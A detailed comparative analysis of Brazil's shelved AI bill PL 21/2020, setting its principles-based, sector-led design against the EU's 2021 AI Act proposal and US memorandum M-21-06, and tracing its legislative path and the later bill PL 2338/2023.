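# Eduardo Bismarck's PL 21/2020 compared with the EU AI Act and US approaches

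## What did PL 21/2020 propose?

PL 21/2020 (*Projeto de Lei*, or bill, no. 21 of 2020) was the first general bill on artificial intelligence to pass a chamber of Brazil's Congress. Eduardo Bismarck, a federal deputy from the north-eastern state of Ceará and then a member of the PDT party, introduced it in February 2020. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed a rewritten version in September 2021. In December 2024 the Senate passed a different AI bill, PL 2338/2023, and shelved Bismarck's.

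Bismarck wanted a principles-based law, which sets out aims and values and leaves specific duties to later rules or industry codes. How closely the bill fit that description depends on the version. The original text that Bismarck introduced had sixteen articles, including lists of rights and duties. The approved text, which the Chamber sent to the Senate, had ten articles and neither list. Critics wrote about both versions, so it matters which one a given criticism addresses.

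### Bismarck's case for the bill

In *Projeto de Lei no 21/2020 e a regulação da Inteligência Artificial (I.A.)*, the labour judge Oscar Krost reviewed the original text article by article and summarised Bismarck's attached justification. Bismarck argued that AI was transforming societies, economic sectors and the world of work, and that its spread was inevitable. He promised a human-centred approach that would also serve innovation, productivity and sustainability. He also stressed training, and data protection under the LGPD (*Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados*, Brazil's general data protection law of 2018).

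Bismarck's main outside reference was the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. In the first half of 2019, it presented principles for responsible AI, which 42 countries signed, including Brazil. The five principles are inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Bismarck's draft had six: beneficial purpose, human centrality, non-discrimination, transparency and explainability, security, and accountability. His list is nearly the same as the OECD's, apart from splitting "human-centred values and fairness" into human centrality and non-discrimination.

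When the Senate opened a panel of jurists to work on AI legislation on 30 March 2022, Bismarck described the bill as *principiológico* (built on principles), according to the Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). He said he and his colleagues had deliberately not tried to foresee everything AI involves. They wanted to set some parameters while leaving room for AI to develop in Brazil and bring patents, university research and wealth. Two years later, at the Senado Federal's *15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), he put more emphasis on foreign investment. He argued that big technology companies ignore borders but need legal certainty in Brazil to invest there. He also hoped the law would put human beings first and serve as an example to the world. He did not cite European or American law in either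 speech.

Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, the judge who chaired the panel of jurists, saw the difficulty Bismarck was trying to avoid, and told the March 2022 meeting that it was risky to answer questions nobody had yet formulated. Filipe Medon, another member, had the opposite worry, that a law might merely repeat principles from international documents and provide no concrete remedy for problems such as algorithmic discrimination. Medon's warning applies to both versions of PL 21/2020, but especially to the approved text.

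### The path through Congress

Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates the bill's introduction to 4 February 2020. The bill reached the Chamber's science and technology committee eight days later and was still there in October. In July 2021 the Chamber put it on the fast track (*regime de urgência*), which let the full house vote on it directly. Digital Policy Alert lists the Chamber's approval of the bill on 6 July 2021, but that was probably the fast-track vote, because the software industry association ABES reported that the bill was on the fast track and still awaiting its vote at a public hearing held apparently on 8 July. Researchers and industry bodies at the hearing urged Congress to be careful.

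Salomão, Leme and colleagues at the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university and think tank, argued in *Nota Técnica sobre o Projeto de Lei 21/2020* that the fast track was incompatible with the public debate the subject needed. They contrasted it with the European Commission's draft AI Act of 21 April 2021, which the Commission published after receiving 1,215 contributions. Their note covered all sixteen articles of the bill's original text.

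On 29 September 2021, the Chamber voted on a substitute text by the bill's rapporteur, Luisa Canziani, a deputy from Paraná. (A rapporteur reports on a bill to colleagues and can propose a new version.) The fullest account of the debate is Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova auxílio social para gás de cozinha*, named after a cooking-gas subsidy approved in the same session. Canziani, not Bismarck, invoked Europe. She told the Chamber that she had taken risk-based management from the European Union and concepts of AI from the OECD, and that failing to approve the bill that day would inhibit investment. The Rio Times reported that she also argued that the technology was constantly evolving, which is close to Bismarck's reason for preferring principles.

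The left-wing PT dropped its attempt to postpone the vote and supported the bill. Only PSOL, a smaller left-wing party, opposed it; its deputy Talíria Petrone objected that there had been too little discussion and too few public hearings. The bill passed 413 to 15, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian “Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2021). The official summary, the Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 29/09/2021* (2021), records that Bismarck thanked Canziani and a federal judge, Caroline Tauk, for the result. Tauk was one of the researchers who signed the critical technical note, so she seems to have stayed involved.

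The Chamber's president signed the text and sent it to the Senate the next day. The Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020* (2020) dates the bill's formal reading there to 3 February 2022. Senators then gave the panel of jurists 120 days to help draft a substitute for three pending AI bills, including PL 21/2020. On 10 December 2024 the Senate approved PL 2338/2023 and declared Bismarck's bill *prejudicado*, or moot, together with six others. Digital Policy Alert lists the outcome as "rejected", which is a little misleading, since the bill lapsed because another one passed.

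### What the approved text contained

Art. 2 of the approved text (in English translation, the Chamber of Deputies' *Bill of Law No. 21, of 2020*, 2020) defines an AI system as a computational system that works from goals set by humans and can, by processing data, learn to perceive, interpret and interact with its environment. It does this by making predictions, recommendations, categorisations or decisions. The definition covers machine learning, logic-based systems and statistical methods, but a separate paragraph exempts automation that runs purely on predefined parameters and cannot learn in this way. The exemption fits awkwardly with the definition because many logic-based systems consist of fixed rules written by a programmer. A hand-written program that decides who gets a welfare benefit would probably fall outside the law, even if its decisions did great harm.

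Art. 4 lists fifteen foundations for AI in Brazil, including human rights, non-discrimination and data protection as well as free enterprise, free competition and "the freedom of business models". The same article encourages self-regulation through codes of conduct and guides to good practice. Under its closing paragraph, these documents "may serve as indicative elements of compliance", so a company under investigation could presumably cite its adherence to an industry code as evidence. Clara Iglesias Keller, a member of the panel of jurists, spoke against encouraging self-regulation when the bill was before the Senate. She argued that the mere existence of such an instrument does not indicate compliance, and that the specialist literature advises against self-regulation where fundamental rights are at stake. She was open to hybrid arrangements that would vary with the sector and the degree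 of risk.

Most of the eight principles in Art. 5 are broad, covering beneficial purpose, human centrality, security and the like. Transparency is the most concrete. People would have a right to clear information in three cases:

- when they are communicating directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot;
- on the identity of the company responsible for the system, or of the individual who operates it alone;
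- on the general criteria that guide the system, where there is a potential for relevant risk to fundamental rights.

All of this is subject to the protection of commercial and industrial secrets. Under the right to know the criteria, a rejected loan applicant could learn roughly how the lender's model works, but it would not entitle her to the reasons for her own refusal.

Art. 5 also provides that training an AI system on copyright-protected data and texts is not infringement, as long as it does not affect the owner's normal exploitation of the work. Mariana Giorgetti Valente, another of the jurists, explained to the panel that Brazilian developers might want a similar rule because several other countries already permit this kind of database mining. Developers there can use Brazilian data, while Brazilian developers have no equivalent permission at home.

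Art. 6 contains the provisions that matter most for regulation. Under subsidiary intervention, the state may make specific AI rules "only when absolutely necessary" to guarantee compliance with existing law. Under sectoral regulation, the existing authority in each field acts within that field's own rules. Risk-based management requires any intervention to match the risk of the particular system.

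Suppose the health regulator wanted a rule for software that ranks emergency patients. Under the bill, it would first have to show that current law could not be upheld without the new rule. It would also have to carry out a regulatory impact analysis and hold a public consultation. In deciding how strict to make the rule, it would have to weigh the severity and likelihood of harm against the software's social and financial benefits, and against the risks of similar systems without AI (here, presumably, the hospital's previous triage procedure). If that procedure also led to mistakes, they would count in the software's favour.

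For low-risk systems, Art. 6 directs the government to encourage innovation with flexible techniques. If an authority finds high risk, it may request information on the operator's security and prevention measures, subject to trade secrets. The bill does not define "high risk" and attaches no other special power to it. Art. 6 also makes fault-based liability (the victim must show negligence or intent) the general rule, with exceptions for consumers and public services.

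Under Art. 8 and regulations from the federal executive, sector bodies would monitor how operators manage risk, "establish rights, duties, and responsibilities" and recognise self-regulatory institutions. These bodies would have set most of the law's specific obligations, but only after meeting the conditions in Art. 6. Art. 9 reserves legislation on AI to the federal level.

The approved text bans no uses of AI, sets no fines and creates no new authority. It would have given sector bodies no penalties to impose, though they could perhaps have relied on those in their own statutes.

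### What the rewrite removed

The original text had no fines either, but it specified who had duties. Its Art. 2 defined "AI agents" and divided them into development agents, who plan, build, test or deploy a system, and operation agents, who monitor and run it. The approved text still refers to agents in "the development and operation chain" but does not define them.

According to Krost, Art. 9 of the original text required AI agents to adequately assess a system's objectives, benefits and risks before deploying it, and to shut down any system they were responsible for once human control was no longer possible. They also had to answer for their systems' decisions, as provided by law, and protect the systems continuously against cyber threats. Art. 7 gave affected people a right to request information, including about the use of their sensitive data, and Art. 8 confirmed that they could go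 to court individually or collectively. The transparency and security principles of the approved text retain parts of this, but not the explicit shutdown duty.

Other changes involve only a word or two. The original text defined non-discrimination as a prohibition on using AI for discriminatory, unlawful or abusive ends, while the approved text defines it as "mitigation of the possibility" of such use. The approved text also drops respect for labour rights, which was one of the original foundations. Krost had already complained that Bismarck's draft included government, business, civil society and academia in AI governance but left out workers. The approved text kept those four groups and did not add workers.

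The approved text also dropped the AI impact report. In the original text, AI agents would use this report to describe a system's life cycle and their measures for managing risk at each phase, including risks to security and privacy. Art. 13 allowed federal, state and municipal authorities to request its publication where pertinent. This power was fairly weak because the text set no penalty for refusing, but it could have made a developer's own account of the risks public. The approved text would have agents document their "internal management process" and let an authority request security information in high-risk cases, but it doesn't provide for publishing either. In 2021, the PT proposed a prior impact study for high-risk AI projects, with a public report, but the Chamber voted it down.

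The original bill imposed duties but set no penalties. Salomão and colleagues still read the duties as binding law, noting that Bismarck's own justification called the principles, rights and duties mandatory, but they wanted penalties added. Krost feared that the draft was so abstract that it might end up as a mere recommendation. Salomão and colleagues' reading fits the original text better, because Art. 9 assigned specific duties to identifiable people. Canziani's rewrite removed that article, and Krost's fear fits the approved text much better than the draft he was reading. Bismarck's case for a flexible law does not fully explain the change, because a duty to shut down a system that has escaped human control does not require anyone to predict which systems will exist.

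The EU proposal of April 2021 sorted AI uses into risk tiers set in the law itself. It would ban some practices, impose detailed duties on high-risk uses and fine violations. The United States had no general AI statute in 2021. Federal agencies applied existing law in their own fields, and some states and cities added their own rules.

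## How did it differ from the EU's 2021 proposal?

The European Commission built its proposal on EU product safety law. A company that wants to sell lifts or toys in Europe must first show that they meet certain requirements, and national inspectors can order unsafe ones off the market. The Commission wanted similar rules for risky kinds of AI. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, traced much of the wording to a 2008 decision on product safety. The approved text of PL 21/2020 instead starts from the assumption that existing law will usually be enough, so regulators would have to justify anything more.

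### How the EU proposal worked

The proposal sorted AI into four tiers. The top tier consisted of four banned practices:

- using subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm;
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of a group due to age or disability, with the same requirement of likely harm;
- social scoring by public authorities, where a "trustworthiness" score leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated context;
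- live biometric identification by police in public places, such as facial recognition, except for certain purposes and with independent authorisation.

These bans were narrower than they look. The Commission's example of subliminal manipulation was an inaudible sound that keeps lorry drivers driving longer than is safe. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the manipulation bans might have little practical effect, because harm often builds up gradually and few vendors would admit intending to distort anyone's behaviour.

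Most of the proposal dealt with the high-risk tier. This tier covered AI in products that already needed safety checks, such as medical devices, and uses listed in an annex under eight areas, including education, employment, credit, policing and migration. The "provider", usually the company that developed the system, would have to manage the system's risks throughout its life, train it on suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design it so that people could oversee it. Before selling it, the provider would have to complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system met these requirements.

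A few systems below this level had only transparency duties. For instance, chatbots had to identify themselves as AI, and users of deepfake software had to label the results. For everything else, the proposal only encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

| | EU proposal | Approved text of PL 21/2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Four practices, some with exceptions | None |
| High-risk uses | Set out in the law and its annexes | No definition; regulators judge each system |
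| Duties before sale | Risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, conformity assessment | No specific checks |
| Transparency to the public | Chatbots, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes | Chatbots, the operator's identity, general criteria where there is a relevant risk to fundamental rights |
| Supervisors | National authorities and an advisory European board | Existing sector bodies |
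| Maximum fine | €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |
| Codes of conduct | Voluntary, mainly for minimal-risk systems | Encouraged for all systems; may help to show compliance |
| Civil liability | A matter for other laws | Fault-based as a general rule |

The lowest tier of the EU proposal looks a lot like the Brazilian approach to AI in general. The EU also allowed some self-regulation in the high-risk tier, where providers of most systems listed in the annex would have carried out their own conformity assessments. But they would have had to meet requirements set by law, and an authority could have demanded their documentation and fined them.

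### Two meanings of "risk-based"

Canziani borrowed the EU's general idea that riskier systems deserve heavier regulation, but the two texts differ on who judges the risk and when.

Under the EU proposal, legislators judge whole categories of use in advance. Every provider in a listed category has the same duties, however useful its product is. Under Art. 6(III) of the approved text, a regulator judges each system separately, taking into account its benefits and the risks of doing the same job without AI.

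The Brazilian test has some merit. If a diagnostic program misses 5% of tumours and the doctors it assists miss 8%, a regulator should want to know both numbers. The EU's list is also crude, because it would put a program that sorts job applications for a single café in the same tier as one that screens millions of people.

The EU proposal's duties would apply even if no official had ever looked at the product, whereas under the Brazilian text a system would face no specific AI rules until some authority had the staff and the inclination to write them. The power in Art. 6 §2 to request security information does little to solve this problem, because an authority would apparently have to establish that a system was high-risk before it could demand the information most useful for establishing that.

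### An example: software that ranks job applicants

The EU proposal's annex explicitly listed recruitment software as high-risk. A company selling software trained on an employer's past hiring decisions to rank applicants by their CVs would therefore have had to meet all the proposal's requirements for providers of high-risk systems.

The maker would have had to check the training data for bias and ensure they were relevant and representative. The data would have had an obvious problem if the employer had mostly hired men. The maker would also have had to write instructions explaining the software's limits and allow a human recruiter to override its rankings. After assessing its own compliance, it would have put a CE mark (the EU's sign of conformity) on the product and registered it in a public database. Once the software was on sale, the maker would have had to monitor it and, within fifteen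 days of learning of them, report any malfunctions that breached fundamental-rights law. Bad data governance alone could have brought the maximum fine.

Under the approved text, a maker of recruitment software would not have had to run any particular test or produce any particular document before selling it. The bill's principles would have applied, including the one on mitigating discriminatory use, and the maker would have had to document its internal management process. A regulator that found high risk could have asked about the maker's safeguards. It isn't obvious which regulator that would have been, because companies in every sector recruit staff, while supervisors such as those for banks and hospitals each cover only their own sector. If a labour authority had taken up the case, it would have had to compare the software with human recruiters, who also discriminate.

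The EU proposal gave the rejected applicant almost nothing directly. It gave her no right to an explanation or to complain to an authority, and the maker's instructions went to the employer, which the proposal called the "user". She could have looked up the product in the public database, but not which employers used it.

The approved text would have given a job applicant ranked by an AI system the right to know the general criteria behind the ranking, subject to trade secrets, if there was a potential for relevant risk to fundamental rights. Hiring discrimination should meet that condition. She could also have learned who operated the system. On paper, she would have been entitled to more information in Brazil than under the EU proposal, even before counting her data protection rights, which existed in both places.

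However, she would first have needed to find out that software had ranked her. The Brazilian bill required disclosure of AI use only when people were communicating directly with the AI, and a program that sorts CVs does not communicate with applicants. If she sued for damages, she would probably have had to prove fault, since a job applicant is not normally a consumer.

### What the critics said

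Data Privacy Brasil, a research and training organisation, criticised the original text in 2021. It argued that Bismarck's bill went against a trend from voluntary standards towards binding rules for specific uses of AI. Although the bill took the form of a law, the organisation thought it relied so heavily on principles that no one could enforce it properly. It also thought the bill's stated objectives were too economic.

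Data Privacy Brasil accepted that strict lists of permitted and prohibited conduct had often failed, and it saw broad principles as a useful guide while institutions matured. But it wanted to combine those principles with firmer limits, so it proposed adding a precautionary principle. Developers would have less discretion as the threat to fundamental rights grew, and in the gravest cases they could not justify using AI at all. This is fairly close to the logic of risk tiers, though without a fixed list.

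The claim about an international trend was better supported for rules on particular uses of AI than for general AI laws. The EU proposal was only a few months old at the time, and no one knew whether it would pass. Even in June 2022, *Brazil's Draft Laws on Artificial Intelligence* described the EU draft as one of the few other attempts at comprehensive regulation. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, based in Washington, sent this analysis of the approved text and two older Senate bills to the Senate's panel of jurists.

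ICNL's main complaint was that Art. 6 gave regulators no criteria for deciding which systems were high risk, which could lead to inconsistent or arbitrary decisions. It suggested criteria such as the degree of human control, the number of people affected, the severity of the harm and how easily someone could notice and remedy it. It added that the EU's tiers were not the only possible model.

The organisation also objected to the bill's reliance on self-regulation. It considered voluntary codes acceptable for low-risk systems, but pointed out that companies can have commercial reasons to ignore them. It suggested stronger powers, such as licensing and bans, for higher-risk systems. It found the transparency rules better suited to notifying people about AI than to explaining how a system worked.

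ICNL was more positive about the bill's definition of AI, which it found closely aligned with the EU's. The techniques listed in the two texts are closely aligned, but ICNL did not discuss the Brazilian exemption for automation that cannot learn. The EU proposal had no such exemption, so a CV-ranking program made entirely of hand-written rules would have been high-risk in Europe and probably exempt in Brazil.

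IRIS, a Brazilian institute for internet research, supported the exemption but little else in the approved text. Its 2022 submission to the jurists, *Brazilian Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (by Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues), contrasted the bill's single definition with the 44 in the EU proposal. Silva and colleagues recognised that the number of definitions is a poor measure of a law, and treated the missing ones as a symptom of missing rights and duties. The EU needed terms such as "importer", for example, partly because it gave importers duties.

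Their objections to the lack of bans, inspections and any right to human review of automated decisions were stronger. They noted that Brazilian authorities were rapidly introducing facial recognition in public places, despite its record of bias against black people, and that the bill set no limits on it. They also wanted to restore impact reports, which Brazilian environmental law already used. The approved text also referred only to AI "in Brazil", while the EU proposal covered foreign providers that sold into the EU and some systems operated abroad.

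The call for penalties that Salomão and colleagues made about the original text applies equally to the approved one.

### Do fixed rules age too quickly?

Bismarck and Canziani's answer to much of this was that AI changes too quickly for legislators to foresee its uses. Their concern with investment also suggests an argument about compliance costs, which matter more in a country trying to catch up. In the explanatory memorandum to its proposal, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total is roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value, which a large foreign company could absorb more easily than a Brazilian start-up.

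Later changes to the EU proposal give them some support. The 2021 draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and the EU had to add them before adopting the AI Act in 2024. The final definition of AI also moved closer to Brazil's, because the Act's recitals exclude systems that only follow rules written by people.

The EU has since changed the timetable too. The bans took effect in February 2025, and most of the high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force in July 2026 and postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties that made the European approach look so strict now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex, including our recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

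The EU's experience is better evidence that detailed rules take a long time to prepare than that they quickly become useless, and it doesn't show that risk tiers were a mistake. The Commission sought the delay largely because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, and recruitment remains on the high-risk list. The proposal also let the Commission add new uses within the eight listed areas without new legislation. The final Act gives rejected job applicants more rights than the proposal did. Employers will have to tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to help decide about them, and the Act includes a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

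### The Senate turns to risk tiers

The panel of jurists that received the submissions from ICNL and IRIS finished its work in December 2022, and its draft was much closer to the EU model than to Bismarck's bill. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, introduced the draft in May 2023 as PL 2338/2023.

Technology companies, unions, artists and civil society groups all lobbied over the bill, according to *Brazil's AI Act*, a comparison with the EU Act by the law firm Barbieri Advogados. Senators weakened the labour protections in the final version, a partial defeat for the unions. A Senate committee approved this version on 5 December 2024, according to Zanatta and Rielli's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (2024). The full Senate approved it five days later. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reported that the bill had attracted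 almost 200 amendments and that the party blocs had reached an agreement before the committee vote.

PL 2338/2023 classifies systems by their potential effect on human life and fundamental rights and sets different rules for each level. It bans some uses, classes recruitment as high-risk and allows fines of up to R$50 million per violation. People affected by high-risk systems could demand an explanation and a human review. The bill also reverses PL 21/2020's approach to copyright, since it would make AI developers pay rights holders.

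The new bill then went to a special committee in the Chamber. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) names Canziani, who had written the approved text of PL 21/2020, as the committee's chair. The rapporteur is Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from Paraíba. The plan lists the pros and cons of different regulatory models as the first topic for hearings, which reopened the argument over risk tiers. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted twelve public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025.

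The powers that the bill gave to regulators also raised a constitutional problem. In Brazil, only the president can propose laws that create or reorganise federal executive bodies, and this bill had come from a senator. Probably for this reason, the government sent Congress a companion bill on 8 December 2025 to establish the national system for AI regulation. In the Senate's version, the national data protection authority (ANPD) leads that system, according to the Brazilian bar institute (IAB Nacional) in *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2025).

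Some business critics still preferred a lighter law. In May 2026 Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026), a São Paulo business daily, warned that the Senate's bill, PL 2338/2023, could undermine the predictability it promised if passed as drafted. The newspaper did not call for a return to PL 21/2020.

The Chamber has repeatedly put off a decision. Its president, Hugo Motta, agreed with Ribeiro on a final report by 19 May 2026 and a vote on 27 May, but TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) reported in August that both dates had been missed. In June, Motta said that Ribeiro was still drafting the report and that he wanted to align the text with the Senate first, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Aligning it first makes sense because any changes by the Chamber would send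 the bill back to the Senate. By mid-July, the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The elections are now over, and Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) reported that the bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November.

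## How close was it to the US approach?

In the United States in 2020 and 2021, the law that applied to an AI system depended mostly on what the system did. A lender's scoring model came under credit law, and software that read X-rays came under the rules for medical devices. *AI Regulation in Brazil* (Belli, Gaspar and Curzi, 2022) called the US approach co-regulation, in which federal agencies publish principles and companies put them into practice. The approved text of PL 21/2020 would also have left AI to existing authorities, and its Art. 6 reads a lot like the instructions the White House gave federal agencies in November 2020.

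### What US agencies were doing

One of Belli and colleagues' examples is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. In April 2020 the FTC published guidance asking companies to make their algorithms transparent, explainable, fair and empirically sound. Those terms are about as broad as the principles in the Brazilian bill. But the FTC also reminded companies that two older statutes, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, already covered automated decisions. The second requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, at least on request. The approved Brazilian text offered a rejected borrower only the general criteria behind the system.

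The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had an action plan in 2021 for medical software that uses machine learning. The agency was considering a framework for monitoring such software from development through use by patients and doctors, because a program that learns can change after the FDA has reviewed it.

No single US federal authority supervised companies' use of AI, according to *Regulamentos sobre IA nos EUA, União Europeia e China* (Silva, Garcia and colleagues, 2022), a study the law firm Baptista Luz presented to the Brazilian Senate's panel of jurists. Several agencies had instead asserted their existing powers, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination. In February 2022, some members of Congress introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would have made companies assess the impact of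 their automated decisions and given the FTC 50 more staff to enforce the rules.

### The White House memorandum and Art. 6

On 17 November 2020 Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, sent federal agencies memorandum M-21-06, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*. It explained how to decide whether to regulate AI in the private sector and warned against "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine called the framework light-touch in *White House Finalizes AI Regulatory Framework and Directs Agencies to Develop Plans* (2020). Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* described the memorandum as reasoned and nuanced, but raised concerns about its long-term effect on AI regulation.

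| | Memorandum M-21-06 | Art. 6 of the approved text |
|---|---|---|
| New rules | Only after the agency decides that federal regulation is necessary | Only when "absolutely necessary" to guarantee compliance with existing law |
| Sectors | Room for sector-specific approaches, with central coordination | The existing authority in each field, within that field's rules |
| Weighing risk | Against AI's benefits and the system it would replace or assist | Against AI's benefits and the risks of similar systems without AI |
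| Public participation | "Ample opportunities" at all stages of rule-making | Public consultation before any rule, preferably online |
| Impact analysis | Costs and benefits of each option, in money where possible | Regulatory impact analysis before any rule, under existing Brazilian law |

The two texts are most alike in how they weigh risk. Under both, regulators should consider what would happen without the AI system. The memorandum goes a little further by adding that regulations "presumably should permit" an application that reduces the overall risk.

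The Brazilian bill limits regulators' power to make new rules more than the US memorandum does. Suppose a regulator found that children were becoming dependent on talking toys, and no current law dealt with the problem. Under the memorandum, a US agency that Congress had given power over toys could justify a rule by pointing to a clear public need. Under Art. 6 of the bill, a Brazilian regulator could make a rule only to uphold existing law, so it might have had to wait for Brazil's Congress to act. It could perhaps have relied on the bill's own principles, which would have become existing law once the bill passed, but a toy company would surely have disputed that.

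The memorandum also covers points that Art. 6 omits. It has the White House's regulatory review office circulate significant draft rules among the agencies, while the approved Brazilian text names no coordinator. It also asks agencies to treat similar AI functions consistently across sectors. For higher-risk systems, it tells agencies to consider the effect on individuals, the setting, the need for backup systems, and how people could detect and correct errors. ICNL wanted such criteria in the Brazilian bill.

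Vought's memorandum calls "targeted" conformity assessment schemes essential to a flexible approach. The EU proposal required such assessments for all high-risk AI, but the approved Brazilian bill does not mention them. On this point, the bill was lighter than the approach of the first Trump administration, which itself wanted light regulation.

Both texts encourage alternatives to regulation. The memorandum suggests pilot programmes, waivers and voluntary standards. Art. 7 of the approved text promotes sectoral self-regulation and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. The memorandum also warns that relying on industry's work must not entrench companies already in the market.

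### Did the bill borrow from it?

No source documents that Bismarck or Canziani used the memorandum, and similar wording alone does not show that they did. The dates would have allowed it. The budget office asked for comments on a draft on 13 January 2020, according to Justia's *Management and Budget Office January 13, 2020* (2020), about three weeks before Bismarck introduced his bill. The final version came out ten months before the Chamber approved Canziani's rewrite. But Canziani credited the European Union with risk-based management and did not mention the United States.

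Art. 6 could also plausibly have come from Brazilian sources. The lawyer Ivo Corrêa presented *Regulação de IA no Brasil* (2021), a set of slides, for a Chamber hearing in August 2021. He suggested judging an AI system's effective risk by asking how a similar system without AI would work. He also wanted regulation to fit each sector's existing rules and the definition of AI to include examples of techniques. All three ideas are in the text that the Chamber passed the following month. His slides discuss the OECD and Europe but name no American source. For impact analysis, Art. 6 cites a 2020 Brazilian decree and Brazil's 2019 Economic Freedom Act.

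The evidence for a likeness to US policy therefore comes from the texts themselves. Among commentators, the digital lawyer Patrícia Peck Pinheiro came closest to drawing the comparison, in *Contribuições para regulação de inteligência artificial* (2022). Writing to the Senate's jurists, she described the US model as decentralised and self-regulated through codes of conduct, with more freedom for states and for industries such as drones and smart cars. A few pages later she criticised laws that state open principles and leave the rules to each sector's regulator. She argued that such laws fail to provide legal certainty because every regulator decides in its own way and time. Her description fits the approved text well, although she doesn't name it there. She proposed a hybrid in which Congress would define bands of risk and different bodies would regulate the more serious ones.

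### Where the likeness breaks down

The most obvious difference is that PL 21/2020 was a statute covering every sector, while the memorandum was an instruction from the White House to its own agencies. A statute is harder to reverse. President Biden issued an AI order in October 2023, and *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) counts over 100 tasks in it for more than 50 federal bodies. President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term in January 2025 (*Comparing Apples to Oranges*, 2025). Bismarck wanted legal certainty for investors, and in this respect his bill offered more of it than the US model did. It would also have given companies a legal basis for challenging rules that weren't "absolutely necessary".

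The second difference is in existing law. US agencies could take a relaxed approach to new AI rules partly because they already had concrete rules and the power to enforce them. The FDA can keep an unsafe device off the market whether or not it contains AI. Brazil also had a health regulator, a central bank and a strong consumer code, but the bill departed from some of its existing law. Brazilian consumer law generally lets a customer claim full damages from any of the companies responsible for a harm. Art. 6 kept strict liability for consumer cases but limited each company's share to its "effective participation" in the harm. Belli and colleagues argued that the bill contradicted existing consumer protection law, and this looks like one of the places where it did.

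They also compared Brazil's efforts with those abroad, which in their view had reached a stage that "surpasses mere principle-based approaches". They pointed to the EU's comprehensive proposal, the work of the FDA and the US defence department in their own fields, and China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022. Those rules required companies to tell users the criteria behind recommendations and give them some control.

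This judgement is hard to dispute for the EU and China, but the American examples are weaker. The FDA document was a plan, and the defence department's was a short set of ethical principles under five headings, such as traceability and reliability. If the US had moved past principles, it was mainly because its agencies were enforcing older statutes. That still counts against PL 21/2020, since a law that adds principles needs firmer rules to back them, but it does not show that the US had found better rules for AI specifically.

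Belli and colleagues' broader criticism uses the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators don't know early on what a technology will do, but by the time they know, people depend on it and it is hard to change. Belli and colleagues thought Brazil had combined the two disadvantages by legislating early, without learning much first, and choosing rules that would have little effect. The White House memorandum did try to collect information, giving agencies until May 2021 to report on their powers over AI, its most important uses in their fields and any rules they were planning. The approved text gave sector bodies the job of monitoring risks but set no similar deadline.

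### Who may regulate: Art. 9 and the American states

Art. 9 of the approved text made the federal government exclusively responsible for legislating on AI, to keep the law uniform across Brazil. It oddly calls AI systems "technological representations" from information technology and computer science, probably to place them in the category of *informática* (computing), which Art. 22 of Brazil's Constitution already reserves for federal legislation.

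American states need no such permission to legislate. Silva, Garcia and colleagues cite a count of 33 state AI laws and bills in 2021. Vought's memorandum had already said that agencies might use their powers against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative" state laws that prevented a national market, though it also told them to consider holding back where a national standard wasn't essential.

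The debate over pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law, has since become much more intense. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the past year of this debate. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

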